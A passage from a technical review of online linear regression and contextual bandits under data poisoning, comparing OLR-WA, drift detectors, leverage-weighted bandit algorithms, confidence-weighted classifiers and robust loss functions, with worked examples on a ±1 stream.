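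The papers motivate confidence-based weights with sentiment analysis, where experts may have verified some of the labels and those examples should get more weight. OLR-WA can't weight examples differently within a batch, because it fits each batch by unweighted least squares. The user would have to put the verified examples in the initial set or in separate batches. Even then, the method as described applies the same W_inc to every later batch, so the user would have to change it by hand whenever a verified batch arrived.

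### The reversal experiments

In a 2023 test, Abu-Shaira and Speegle generated 100 examples with a positive correlation followed by 100 with a negative one, and fed them to the learner ten at a time. When they weighted the new data 20 to 1 over the existing model, the final plane fitted the later examples. When they reversed the weights, they described the plane as a good fit for the earlier examples. They showed these results in figures but gave no scores for them.

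The second outcome is better than the weights imply. After ten reversed batches, the old model still has 61% of the weight. If the reversal was exact, the plane would keep 23% of its original slope under ordinary averaging, and at most about 43% with unit normals. The slope would still have the correct sign, but the plane would fit the earlier data poorly. Either the negative examples were not a mirror image of the positive ones, or the fit looks better in the figure than it would have by a numerical score.

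The later experiments are larger and have scores. Abu-Shaira and colleagues built four artificial datasets in which the relation between covariates and response reverses partway through. DS5 and DS7 have 5,000 examples and 20 covariates, while DS6 and DS8 have 10,000 examples and 200 covariates. A learner should follow the change in DS5 and DS6 but resist it in DS7 and DS8. The score is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average response, and negative for anything worse.

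| Learner | DS5 (follow) | DS6 (follow) | DS7 (resist) | DS8 (resist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLR-WA | 0.985 | 0.936 | 0.978 | 0.932 |
| Least mean squares | 0.985 | 0.938 | negative | negative |
| Recursive least squares | 0.985 | 0.871 | negative | negative |
| Passive-aggressive | 0.978 | 0.911 | negative | negative |
| Least squares on all the data | negative | negative | negative | negative |

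Stochastic gradient descent, its mini-batch version and two regularised variants also had negative scores throughout. Stochastic gradient descent failed on DS5 even though least mean squares, which uses the same update, did well there. The listed settings give stochastic gradient descent enough updates for two passes over the data, so it evidently went back to stored examples from before the change.

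Neither this paper nor the one by Abu-Shaira and Shi, which repeats the scores, states which examples the test sets contained. But no single set of coefficients could score 0.978 on an even mixture of two opposite relations, so nearly all the test examples must follow the later relation in DS5 and DS6 and the earlier one in DS7 and DS8. If the later examples in DS7 and DS8 count as corrupted, r² on those datasets measures error on clean data, so these two results are the ones relevant to an attack.

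On its face, the result is striking: only OLR-WA withstood the reversal. The weights explain most of it. The ratio of 20 to 1 appears in the text as an illustration, but for DS7 and DS8 the experimenters set α to 0.005, which is 199 to 1. Abu-Shaira and Shi also report how the scores change with α:

| Weight on each new batch, α | DS5 | DS6 | DS7 | DS8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.935 | negative | negative |
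| 0.9 | 0.985 | 0.937 | negative | negative |
| 0.5 | 0.986 | 0.602 | negative | negative |
| 0.1 | negative | negative | 0.078 | 0.580 |
| 0.005 | negative | negative | 0.978 | 0.932 |

Even a weight of 0.1 on new batches reduces the score on DS7 from 0.978 to 0.078. The score falls less on DS8 because its batches are larger. With five examples per covariate, a batch has 100 examples in DS7 and 1,000 in DS8, so the learner makes about 36 updates on DS7 and only seven or eight on DS8.

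With α = 0.005 and so few updates, the learner learned almost nothing after its initial fit. Under ordinary averaging, the model fitted to the first tenth of the data would still have at least 83% of the weight at the end of DS7 and 96% at the end of DS8, even if every later batch were reversed.

That suggests an obvious baseline that the papers don't include, which is to fit the first tenth of the data and stop. Their result on DS2, an artificial dataset with 20 covariates and no reversal, indicates how it would do. OLR-WA at α = 0.005 scored 0.9839, compared with 0.9842 for least squares on all the data. The model barely changes after the first tenth at that α, so it had learned almost everything from that tenth. A model that stopped updating there would probably have matched or beaten OLR-WA on DS7, since the reversed batches couldn't have changed it.

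(The score of 0.602 on DS6 at equal weights may be a side effect of the unit normals. Four or so reversed batches would be enough for an ordinary average to adopt the new relation almost completely. With steep coefficients, the average of two nearly opposite normals is a nearly flat plane, and the learner then needs several more batches to become steep again.)

The competing learners were also at a disadvantage because they started from coefficients of zero and kept the same step size or cap throughout, whereas OLR-WA fitted the first tenth of the data at full weight and then reduced the weight of new data to 0.005. Least mean squares could have similarly limited the influence of later data by cutting its step size after the first tenth, and the passive-aggressive learner could have done so by lowering its cap, C.

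The strangest setting was the forgetting factor, λ, for recursive least squares. It was 0.99 on DS5 and DS6, where a short memory was useful, but 0.18 on DS7 and DS8, where a long one was needed. At λ = 0.18, the latest example carries 82% of the total weight. The 2023 paper wrongly describes a higher forgetting factor as giving more weight to the current example, and this mistake may explain the setting. Even if λ were corrected to 1, recursive least squares would only match least squares on all the data, which also had a negative score.

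DS5 and DS7 have the same size, number of covariates and noise level, and the relation reverses in both. They differ in which part of the data the experimenter treats as correct. OLR-WA performs well on each because the experimenter sets α to match that decision, and each setting that works on one dataset fails on the other. Using outside knowledge this way is legitimate, and telling drift from an attack requires such knowledge, but the results are not evidence that the algorithm can recognise corrupted data.

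### A weight that rises with surprise

Choosing α by hand is impractical if the stream may change at any time. Abu-Shaira and Shi therefore developed the adaptive method OLR-WAA, which monitors its performance and changes α when performance shifts.

For each batch, the learner first makes an ordinary update with the default α of 0.5. It then scores the updated model on that batch, for example with r², and stores the score in a window of 11 to 31 entries. It calculates the window's mean μ and standard deviation σ, and sets an alarm threshold at a distance of zσ from the mean, where the user picks z, usually between 1.5 and 2.5. If the latest score crosses the threshold, the learner removes it from the window, converts the deviation into a new α between 0 and 1, and redoes the update with that weight. Larger deviations give larger values of α. The paper calls the method free of hyperparameters,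 although z, the window limits, the batch size and the choice of score are all hyperparameters.

The rule treats surprising data as informative. Suppose that on the ±1 stream with a little noise, r² is normally about 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and z is 2, so the threshold is 0.94. When a single reversed batch arrives, the default update moves the slope from 1 to 0, and r² on the batch drops to about 0. This is far below the threshold, so the learner raises α to 1 or close to it, and the slope becomes −1. When the next clean batch arrives, the same mechanism restores the slope to 1.

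After the lone reversed batch, the adaptive learner's mean squared clean error, summed over all later batches and ignoring noise, is 4, all of it on the next batch. The total is about 1.5 with equal weights (α fixed at 0.5) and about 0.1 with weights of 20 to 1 for the existing model. If the change had been genuine, the adaptive learner would have had no further error after the first changed batch, while the learner with equal weights would have had another 1.5. Compared with equal weights, the automatic weight therefore reduces total error by 1.5 when the change is genuine and increases it by 2.5 when the change is a brief attack.

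An attacker can also avoid triggering the alarm. Each batch has a weight of 0.5 even when its score looks normal, so a series of small changes moves the model quickly. If 40% of every batch is reversed from the start, r² is about 0.04 every time, and the detector has no uncorrupted scores to compare it with. Scores just inside the threshold stay in the window and widen the range the detector accepts, so later changes have to be larger to set off an alarm. For example, if a quarter of the stored scores lie two standard deviations below the usual mean, the standard deviation grows by 22%, and at z = 2 the lower threshold moves from two to almost three of the original standard deviations below the original mean.

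Abu-Shaira and Shi did not run the adaptive version, OLR-WAA, on DS5 to DS8, so the reversal scores in their paper are for OLR-WA with α set by hand. They tested OLR-WAA on three other artificial datasets, each with 10,000 examples and ten covariates. One had an abrupt change, one had a sequence of increasing changes, and one alternated between two relations. OLR-WAA's r² held up better than that of least mean squares, recursive least squares and the passive-aggressive learner, especially after the abrupt change. Recursive least squares, with λ fixed at 0.99, degraded most after that change.

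These are tests of drift, so a learner scores well by adapting to whatever data arrives. In the alternating dataset, the first relation holds for 2,500 examples, the second for the next 1,000, and the first again for another 1,000. A temporary attack could produce the same sequence. If the middle 1,000 examples were corrupted, the learner with the best score in the experiment would have the worst clean error during that block.

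### Triggering a drift detector on purpose

Most drift detectors, like the one in OLR-WAA, raise an alarm that causes the system to replace or quickly update its model. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) studies how an attacker can exploit this. Injecting false data during a stable period can make the system adapt to a change that never happened. During a real change, false data that contradict it can slow or cancel the adaptation. Where labels are expensive, data that only look new can use up the budget for expert labeling.

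An *instance-based* attack scatters individually corrupted examples through the stream, while a *concept-based* attack injects groups of corrupted examples that agree with one another. In regression, scattered sign reversals are instance-based, and a block of reversed examples is concept-based. Outlier filters are more likely to catch scattered examples, because each one conflicts with its neighbours, whereas a consistent group looks like a new relation between inputs and targets.

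Their 2020 experiments used classifiers, not regression models. They combined five standard detectors with the same decision-tree learner on 12 streams of between one million and almost ten million examples. In the first attack, they mislabeled 5% to 25% of the examples, chosen at random. Up to 10%, accuracy fell but remained acceptable. At higher rates, all five detectors began to fail, and on many streams the classifier's accuracy approached that of random guessing.

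The second attack injected between 10 and 100 small false concepts of 250 examples each. It did much more damage than the first, and the classifier eventually did worse than guessing with all five detectors. Even 100 false concepts add only 25,000 examples, about 2.5% of the shortest stream, so the damage came from the examples' coherence and timing rather than their number. Each false concept could cause the system to discard a good model and train a new one on poisoned data.

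Korycki and Krawczyk's detector resisted both attacks better than the other five on all 12 streams. It uses a small neural network, a restricted Boltzmann machine, that learns to reconstruct recent data. The detector signals drift when the trend in the network's reconstruction error changes. Two additions protect the network's training. One reduces the influence of extreme examples on each update, and the other switches off inputs that a noise model marks as corrupted. Tested separately, the first helped more against scattered corruption and the second more against false concepts. Without either addition, the network did only slightly better than the standard detectors.

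This success depends on Korycki and Krawczyk's assumption that genuine drift becomes more prevalent as the stream continues, while poisoned examples form only a small part of the data, perhaps at intervals. Their injected concepts fit this assumption because each ended after 250 examples. A reversed block that lasted as long as a genuine change would violate it, and no detector can separate the two from the data alone. Korycki and Krawczyk also generated the false concepts without reference to the detector, so the experiments don't show how well it would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

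*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) examines the opposite failure, in which a detector misses a real change. Many detectors compare the data in two windows. If the windows are adjacent, slide along the stream together and hold 100 examples each, the detector misses every pattern that repeats after exactly 100 examples. For example, an attacker could reverse the first 40 responses in each hundred, and any two windows would contain the same number of reversed responses. Detectors that check only once per batch are even easier to evade, because any change can go unnoticed within a batch. In simulations, the detectors missed almost exactly the changes that the theory predicted. Far fewer of these patterns go undetected if the reference window keeps growing, or if several detectors with different windows are combined.

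Evading a model and its detector together can be harder than evading either alone. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that some attacks that fooled malware classifiers did not work well against the detector. In those tests, the detector sent the most unusual files to a human analyst. In OLR-WAA, an alarm instead gives the new batch more weight, so an attacker who wants to move the model has no reason to avoid setting it off.

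Abu-Shaira and Speegle suggested a more cautious response in 2023. When a batch conflicts with the model, the learner could collect several more before deciding whether they show a new relation or an outlier, and then raise the weight of whichever side the user prefers. OLR-WAA automates only the preference for new data. On the ±1 stream, a learner that waited for three conflicting batches in a row before adapting would ignore a single reversed batch. After a genuine reversal, however, its squared error would be 4 for three batches instead of one. An attacker who could corrupt three batches in a row would also still be able to change the model.

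## Giving less weight to examples in poorly covered directions

A learner can also weight each example by its covariates. When an example has high leverage, there are few past examples that could reveal a false response, so a cautious learner would give it less weight. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows how much to reduce the weight.

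The setting is the linear contextual bandit. In each round, a learner receives a set of possible actions, each described by a covariate vector, and picks one. It then sees only that action's reward, which is a linear function of the covariates plus noise. The problem is therefore a regression in which the learner partly chooses the covariates.

An attacker sees the chosen action and its true reward, then adds a corruption c_t. The learner therefore observes

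y_t = w*·x_t + ξ_t + c_t

where ξ_t is noise of typical size R. The *corruption level* C is the sum of all the |c_t|. Regret in this setting is the total clean reward that the learner loses by not always picking the best action.

### Separating noise from corruption

Online ridge regression is recursive least squares without forgetting, started from coefficients of zero and a matrix aI. Substituting the formula for y into its solution splits the error of the coefficients into three parts:

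w_t − w* = A_t⁻¹ Σ x_i ξ_i + A_t⁻¹ Σ x_i c_i − a A_t⁻¹ w*

The sums run over the earlier rounds. The first part comes from noise, the second from corruption, and the third from the pull towards zero.

He and colleagues measure each part by the norm ‖v‖_A = √(vᵀAv), which weights errors more heavily in directions with more data. This norm is convenient because the prediction error at x is at most the leverage of x times ‖w_t − w*‖_A. The noise part has a norm of order R√d, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the stream's length. The pull towards zero contributes at most √a·S, where S is an upper bound on the length of w*.

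For the corruption part, the triangle inequality gives

‖A_t⁻¹ Σ x_i c_i‖_A ≤ Σ |c_i| · (leverage of x_i)

Earlier analyses then replaced every leverage with its largest possible value, L/√a, where L is the length of the longest covariate vector. This bounds the corruption part by CL/√a, which is of order C. The bound is crude because it treats every corrupted example as if it pointed in a direction with no data.

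The learner adds a bonus to each action's predicted reward and picks the action with the highest total. The bonus is the action's leverage times a margin β, which is meant to cover the possible error ‖w_t − w*‖_A. If β is at least as large as the error, the regret in each round is at most 2β times the leverage of the chosen action.

Over T rounds, these leverages sum to at most order √(dT). On the ±1 stream with a = 1, for example, the leverage in round t is 1/√t, and the sum is about 2√T. Without corruption, β is of order R√d and the regret is of order d√T. With the crude bound, β also includes C, which adds a term of order C√(dT) to the regret. For one covariate, a million rounds and C = 100, that term is about 100,000, compared with 1,000 for the regret without corruption.

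### Capping the product of weight and leverage

He and colleagues give each example the weight

s_t = min{1, α / √(x_tᵀ A_t⁻¹ x_t)}

where α is a threshold that the designer chooses. Examples with a leverage of at most α count fully. Above the threshold, the weight falls in inverse proportion to the leverage, so an example with a leverage of 10α has a weight of 0.1. The matrix A now contains the weighted examples, aI + Σ s_i x_i x_iᵀ.

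The corruption part of the error becomes at most Σ |c_i| s_i · (leverage of x_i). When an example arrives, its weight times its leverage is at most α. Its leverage can't rise later, because new examples only add to A. Hence

‖A_t⁻¹ Σ s_i x_i c_i‖_A ≤ α Σ |c_i| ≤ αC

This argument does not depend on who chose the covariates, so the bound also holds in ordinary online regression.

A small α limits the corruption but makes the learner slower to use honest examples in new directions. In the regret bound, the rounds with full weight still contribute leverages of order √(dT). In a round with reduced weight, the leverage equals s_t · (leverage)² / α, and the sum of s_t · (leverage)² over all such rounds is of order d. Those rounds therefore contribute d/α. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

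(R√d + αC) · (√(dT) + d/α)

Setting α = R√d/C makes αC equal to R√d, so the corruption only doubles the margin. The regret is then of order d√T + dC, so the corruption adds a term instead of multiplying the first one by C. The theorem uses α = (R√d + √a·S)/C and a = R²/S², which gives the same order. For one covariate, a million rounds and C = 100, the two terms are 1,000 and 100.

No learner can do much better, even if it knows C. Regret of order d√T is unavoidable even without corruption, and Bogunovic and colleagues proved in 2021 that an attacker can force regret of order dC. To see why, imagine d unrelated actions, one of which is better than the rest. The attacker makes that action look ordinary each time the learner tries it, until the attacker's budget runs out. The learner doesn't know which action is being hidden, so it has to try each of the d actions as many times as it would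 take to exhaust the budget.

### One common and one rare covariate

Suppose 999 examples have x = (1, 0), and then one arrives with x = (0, 1) and a response that the attacker has raised by 100. The matrix A started at 1 in both directions. Without weights, this example moves the second coefficient by 50, as in the earlier case of a covariate that had always been 0.

With α = 0.1, the rare example has a leverage of 1 and therefore a weight of 0.1. Its corruption moves the second coefficient by 0.1 × 100/1.1, or 9.1. This is an error of 9.5 in the norm used for the theorem, just below the bound αC = 10. The same corruption on a common example would move the first coefficient by only about 0.1, with or without weights.

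The table also shows what the weights cost. All its examples have x = (0, 1).

| Case | No weights | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift after one response is 100 too high | 50 | 9.1 |
| Clean examples needed to reduce that error to 1 | 98 | 43 |
| Clean examples needed to learn 90% of a coefficient, starting from 0 | 9 | 44 |
| Error after 100 responses that are each 1 too high | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The weights help most against a single large corruption, because the weights of later clean examples gradually increase and these examples soon outweigh it. But clean examples of the rare covariate also start with a weight of 0.1, so the learner needs about five times as many to learn the coefficient as it would without weights. If the noise has size 1 and the true coefficients have a length of at most 1, the theorem's formula for C = 100 gives a smaller α of about 0.024. The corruption then moves the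 estimated coefficient by only 2.4, but learning 90% of the true coefficient from clean data takes about 180 examples.

The weights make almost no difference against 100 slightly corrupted examples with the same total corruption. Each one adds to A in the rare direction, which lowers the leverage of the next one and raises its weight. The rule depends only on how much data a direction has, whether or not the data are corrupted.

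Leverage weights also give some protection against the distant points that Braverman and colleagues used in their last-batch attack. In the simplified version, 100 points at (1, −1) preceded one point at (L, L), and the slope reached zero at L = 10. If the first 100 points have full weight and α is 0.1, the distant point has a leverage of L/10 and a weight of 1/L. The slope becomes (L − 100)/(L + 100), so the attacker needs L = 100 instead of 10 to bring it to zero. By contrast, the sampling learner of Braverman and colleagues is designed to keep such points.

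### When nobody knows the corruption level

The formula for α requires the corruption level C, which a designer rarely knows. He et al. replace it with a guess C̄. If C is at most C̄, the regret is of order d√T + dC̄. If C is higher, they guarantee nothing better than regret proportional to T. Setting C̄ = √T keeps the regret at order d√T for every C up to √T, so the protection adds little regret if there is no attack.

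The method abruptly loses its protection above the guess, and He and colleagues prove that every learner with low regret on clean data has a similar limit. In an example with d unrelated actions, action 1 gives a reward of 1/4 and the others give 1/8. Each choice of another action adds 1/8 to the regret, so a learner whose expected regret is at most U picks the other actions at most 8U times on average. At least one of them is therefore picked at most 8U/(d − 1) times on average, and fewer than 16U/(d − 1) times with probability at least one half.

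Now suppose this neglected action's true reward is 3/8, and the attacker lowers it to 1/8 whenever the learner tries the action. Each reduction uses 1/4 unit of the attacker's budget, so a total budget of 4U/(d − 1) is enough. The learner sees the same rewards as before, so it keeps choosing action 1 and loses 1/8 in almost every round. With 11 actions and U = 1,000, the attacker needs a budget of only 400. Over 100,000 rounds, the learner loses at least 12,300 with probability at least one half.

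A learner that explores more can withstand more corruption but has higher regret on clean data. The argument also assumes that the attacker sees the action first. Otherwise, the attacker would have to lower the neglected action's reward in every round. When the attacker must commit before the learner picks an action, He et al. combine their method with a model-selection scheme by Wei et al. This achieves regret of order d√T + dC without knowing C, where C is now the sum of each round's largest change to any action's reward.

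In ordinary regression the learner doesn't choose the covariates, so an attacker can't exploit a lack of exploration in this way. The designer still has to choose α without knowing C.

### A long block of reversed examples

On the ±1 stream, all examples that could arrive in a given round have the same leverage, so the weight depends only on how much data the learner already has. With α = 0.1 and A starting at 1, the weights rise from 0.1 to 1 over about 180 examples and then stay at 1.

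A long sign-reversed block that arrives after that point gets full weight. If the block follows 1,000 clean examples, the weighted learner's slope crosses zero after 918 reversed examples, compared with 1,000 without weights. The weighted learner is slightly easier to reverse because it gave its earliest clean examples less weight. Each reversed response also adds 2 to C, so the bound αC grows with the block.

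Choosing α for the correct C does not help either. In the earlier stream with 400 of 1,000 examples reversed, C is 800. For noise of size 1 and a slope of at most 1, the theorem's formula gives α = 0.0025. Every example then has a very small weight, between 0.0025 and 0.006, and the pull towards zero becomes noticeable. The final slope depends on where the reversed examples are:

| Position of the 400 reversed examples | No weights | α = 0.0025 |
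|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| Evenly spaced | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| At the end | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Leverage falls as data accumulate, so later examples get more weight and the rule acts like mild forgetting. This does not contradict the theorem, which at 95% confidence allows the slope to be wrong by as much as 2.7 at the end of this stream, enough to include a complete reversal. Reversing a fixed share of the stream makes the regret bound grow in proportion to T, as with the bound of Zhang and Cutkosky.

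### Random subsamples

A year before the leverage rule, *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021) dealt with an unknown C by splitting the data at random. Its learner keeps one estimate from all the data and one from each of several separate subsamples, called levels. Each example goes to level ℓ > 1 with probability 2^(−ℓ), and otherwise to level 1.

If 2^ℓ is at least C, level ℓ receives a total corruption of about 1 or less on average. With high probability, the total stays below a small limit that does not depend on C. So the high levels are nearly clean, although they have little data. In each round, the learner draws a level at random and considers only coefficients consistent with both that level's data and the full data, allowing for a corruption of 2^ℓ in the full data. If no coefficients meet both conditions, it moves up a level.

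This method has regret of order C²d√T when C is unknown, and a simpler version for known C has regret of order Cd√T. The bound for unknown C is useful only while C grows more slowly than T^(1/4). The leverage rule with C̄ = √T is better in theory and needs only one estimate.

Random subsamples don't help on the ±1 stream with 400 reversed examples. A subsample small enough to contain almost no reversed examples would receive only one or two of the 1,000 examples, and each would still have a 40% chance of being reversed.

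### Nonlinear models and stronger attackers

Leverage depends on the matrix A, which a nonlinear model such as a neural network doesn't have. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) replaces leverage with a measure of disagreement. For each function that fits past data well enough, the learner computes how much its prediction differs from the current model's at the new input, relative to how much the two differ on past inputs. It then takes the largest of these ratios. A large value means that past data leave the prediction uncertain, so the example gets a small weight. For linear models, this value is essentially the leverage.

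The regret is of order √(T·D·ln N) + D·C. N measures the size of the function class, and D is its eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which a function's values at the earlier inputs never determine its value at the next. For linear models, this again gives d√T + dC. The proof is harder for general classes. Dividing a linear function by a weight gives another linear function, but a general class need not have this property. Ye and colleagues handle this by grouping examples with similar uncertainty, so that the weights within a group nearly cancel. They also extend the method to decision problems with several steps, where an attacker can corrupt both an action's reward and what happens after it. The computation is practical only if the learner can solve the weighted regression efficiently.

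In all these results, one fixed function generates the clean rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) instead lets an adversary choose new true coefficients every round. Learners for this problem usually pick actions at random and divide each observed reward by the probability of picking that action, which makes the estimates correct on average. But an attacker who sees the action can wait until the learner picks an action that had a probability of 0.01, and the division then multiplies the corruption by 100.

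The paper's algorithm controls this sensitivity with a number for each action, called its radius, instead of the inverse probability. The radius can never decrease, and a term in the rule for choosing actions compensates for the error that corruption can cause. When C is known, the regret is of order d√T + dC. The first term is smaller by a factor of √d than in the previous best bound, from 2024. For general sets of actions, however, the number of candidates the algorithm has to consider grows exponentially with d.

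### Confidence in individual coefficients

He et al. call their rule confidence weighting because the learner can predict confidently at x when its leverage is low. In OLR-WA, confidence instead means declared trust in old data. Older work on classification attaches confidence to each coefficient.

*Confidence-Weighted Linear Classification* (Dredze, Crammer and Pereira, 2008) was motivated by a problem in text classification. Suppose a classifier has learned from many reviews that "liked" is a positive word, and is then trained on a negative review: "I liked this author, but found the book dull." A standard update lowers the coefficients of "liked" and "dull" equally, even though "liked" has appeared in many earlier reviews and "dull" in very few.

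Their learner stores a mean and a variance for each coefficient. Coefficients with a high variance change more, so the coefficient for "dull" receives most of the correction. After each example, the learner makes the smallest change to the coefficients' distribution that gives the observed label a probability of at least η, a setting above one half. In their 2008 tests, an approximate version of the method had a lower error than the passive-aggressive learner on all 12 text classification tasks.

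Like A⁻¹ in recursive least squares, these variances make steps long in poorly covered directions. Long steps speed up learning from correctly labeled data, but they also let a false label on a review with a rare word change that word's coefficient a lot. The leverage weight counteracts this by shortening those steps.

*Adaptive Regularization of Weight Vectors* (Crammer, Kulesza and Dredze, 2009) gives two reasons why confidence-weighted learning is sensitive to wrong labels. Each update must make the observed label probable, so a wrong label can force a drastic change. The update also reduces the variances, so the learner becomes more confident just after moving in the wrong direction, and later corrections are smaller. The existing theory did not cover this case, because the analysis of the number of mistakes in *Exact Convex Confidence-Weighted Learning* (Crammer, Dredze and Pereira,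 2008) applied only to data that some linear classifier could separate perfectly.

Their alternative, AROW (adaptive regularisation of weights), turns the requirement into a penalty. Each update minimises the sum of three terms: the change in the distribution, the squared loss on the new example (with no loss for labels predicted by a sufficient margin), and the remaining uncertainty about that example. A larger value of the parameter r gives the last two terms less weight. This makes the updates smaller, so the learner doesn't have to fit a surprising label fully. Confidence still grows with every update, but more slowly.

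The 2009 experiments flipped labels at random in text and handwritten-digit datasets and ranked four learners on each, 1 being best. As the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 30%, AROW's average rank improved from 1.51 to 1.25, while that of confidence-weighted learning worsened from 1.63 to 2.76. At 30%, even the passive-aggressive learner ranked better than confidence-weighted learning, at 2.08. Accuracy fell as noise increased, which the ranks don't show, and random flips are a milder test than flips chosen by an attacker. In a 2013 journal article with the same title as the 2009 paper, Crammer, Kulesza and Dredze gave mistake bounds for two or more classes without assuming that the data are separable.

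### The regression versions

AROW's advantage in classification does not carry over to regression. With squared loss, as the 2009 paper notes in passing, the method is essentially recursive least squares. Vaits, Moroshko and Crammer (2013), in *Second-Order Non-Stationary Online Learning for Regression*, call this version AROWR and write its update as

w_{t+1} = w_t + r_t Σ_t x_t / (r + x_tᵀ Σ_t x_t)

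Σ_{t+1}⁻¹ = Σ_t⁻¹ + x_t x_tᵀ / r

Here r_t is the residual, r is the fixed parameter, and the matrix Σ_t starts as the identity. Every example has the same sample weight, 1/r. Multiplying the second line by r shows that this is recursive least squares without forgetting, started from r times the identity matrix. On the ±1 stream with 400 of 1,000 examples reversed, r = 10 gives a slope of 0.198 instead of 0.2. A single outlier still shifts the estimate in proportion to its residual.

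Vaits and colleagues were concerned with drift. As data accumulate, Σ shrinks towards zero in the directions they cover, and the learner almost stops changing. They propose two remedies:

- *ARCOR* resets Σ to the identity matrix whenever its smallest eigenvalue falls below a threshold. It also keeps the coefficients within a ball of fixed radius. An older method resets after a fixed number of examples.
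- *LASER* adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ in every round, which keeps the steps from vanishing.

Both have regret bounds against a sequence of changing coefficients, and the average regret approaches zero if the total change in the coefficients grows more slowly than the length of the stream. These are dynamic regret bounds, so a learner does better by this measure if it follows a reversed block.

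An attacker can exploit ARCOR's resets. On the ±1 stream with r = 1 and a threshold of 0.01, the first reset comes after 100 examples. One reversed example would move a slope of 1 by only 0.02 just before the reset, but would move it all the way to zero just after. The timing depends only on the covariates, so an attacker who sees them and knows the settings can calculate it. The ball limits the effect of outliers. With a radius of 2, a response of 101 just after the reset can raise the slope only to 2 instead of 51. The ball doesn't protect against sign reversal, because −1 is as far from zero as 1.

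LASER has no such vulnerable periods, but its steady step size makes it behave like a learner with a forgetting factor. If it adds 0.0001 to Σ each round on this stream, its long-run step size is about 0.01, and 70 reversed examples in a row move its estimate of the slope from 1 to below zero.

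## Giving less weight to examples with large prediction errors

Unlike leverage, the residual can separate clean examples from reversed ones on the ±1 stream. At a slope of 1, a noise-free clean example has a residual of 0 and a reversed one has a residual of size 2. Many robust methods use this difference by giving less weight to examples with larger residuals. Some change the loss function and others limit the gradients, but each can be written as a formula for the weight.

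### Loss functions as weights

Least mean squares takes a gradient step on the squared loss ½r². With another loss ρ(r), the step becomes γρ′(r)x, where ρ′ is the derivative. This is a least-mean-squares step with the sample weight

s = ρ′(r) / r

The absolute loss |r| has a derivative of +1 or −1, so its weight is 1/|r|. The Huber loss equals ½r² when |r| is at most a threshold τ and is linear beyond it, so its weight is 1 up to the threshold and τ/|r| beyond it.

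Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit h to length h. The squared loss has a gradient of length |r|‖x‖, so clipping gives each example the weight min{1, h/(|r|‖x‖)}. For covariates of length 1, this is the Huber weight with τ = h. The cap in PA-I is similar, because once it takes effect, the update is an absolute-loss step of size C.

Other weights fall faster as the residual grows. The inverse multiquadratic weight, 1/(1 + r²/c²), is roughly proportional to 1/r² for large residuals, and hard rejection gives a weight of 0 to every example whose residual exceeds c.

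The table compares these rules on the ±1 stream with a step size of 0.01 and both τ and c set to 1. In the middle columns, the learner starts from a slope of 1. The last column gives the learner's long-run average slope when it starts from 0 and each example has a 40% chance of being reversed.

| Rule | Weight | Slope after one response of 101 | Slope after 20 reversed in a row | Slope with 40% reversed at random |
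|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 1 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.2 |
| Absolute loss | 1/\|r\| | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Huber loss | min{1, 1/\|r\|} | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Inverse multiquadratic | 1/(1 + r²) | 1.0001 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Hard rejection | 1 or 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 or −1 |

Under squared loss, each reversed example moves the slope 1% of the way to −1, while under absolute loss it moves the slope by a fixed 0.01. The gap between the two slopes grows after the block. Twenty clean examples then bring the slope back to 1 under absolute loss, but only to 0.70 under squared loss.

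Absolute loss does best on the scattered corruption because it behaves like a median. Each clean example raises the slope by 0.01, each reversed one lowers it by 0.01, and most examples are clean. Huber loss with τ = 1 loses most of this advantage because, near the true slope, clean examples have small residuals and move the slope only slightly, while reversed ones still move it by the maximum amount. Lowering τ to 0.1 would raise the long-run slope from 0.33 to 0.93.

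As with PA-I, a long covariate vector lets an attacker move the slope further under all of these rules except clipping.

### Absolute loss under random corruption

Pesme and Flammarion (2020), in *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the ℓ1 loss*, proved how quickly absolute loss finds the true coefficients when an attacker corrupts a share p of the responses. Their model is

y = w*·x + ξ + b

Here x is Gaussian with mean zero, ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and b is the corruption. The corruption is zero with probability 1 − p and can otherwise take any value, but it must be independent of x and ξ. Such an attacker is called oblivious, which is a stricter condition here than fixing the changes in advance. Reversing a response changes it by −2w*·x, which depends on x, so the theorem does not cover sign-reversed data.

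The strict assumption lets the guarantee hold for any p below 1, well past the usual breakdown point of one half. A corrupted response pushes the coefficients along x or −x. Since x is equally likely to point either way, whatever b is, these pushes cancel on average. (The argument fails for an intercept, which acts as a covariate that is always 1. If an attacker adds 1,000 to 60% of the responses, every one of them pushes the intercept upwards.)

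The learner stores only its current coefficients and their running average:

w_{t+1} = w_t + γ_t sign(r_t) x_t

The step size γ_t shrinks as 1/√t, and the final estimate is the running average. For a convex loss without strong curvature, the standard analysis of this kind of method gives an error of order 1/√n after n examples. The absolute loss looks like a bad case because it is linear except for a kink at zero.

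Gaussian data smooth out the kink. Let Δ² be the mean squared clean error of the coefficients w. For a given b, the residual is Gaussian with mean b and variance σ² + Δ². Without corruption, the expected absolute loss is therefore

√(2/π) · √(σ² + Δ²)

This function curves like the squared loss when Δ is small compared with σ, and is nearly straight when Δ is large. Corruption multiplies its curvature near the true coefficients by 1 − p_eff, where p_eff is the effective share of outliers. An outlier of size b contributes 1 − exp(−b²/2σ²) to this share, so a change of one standard deviation counts as 0.39 of an outlier and a change of three standard deviations counts as 0.99.

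The curvature improves the rate from 1/√n to 1/n. The main term in the bound on the mean squared clean error is of order

σ²d / ((1 − p_eff)² n)

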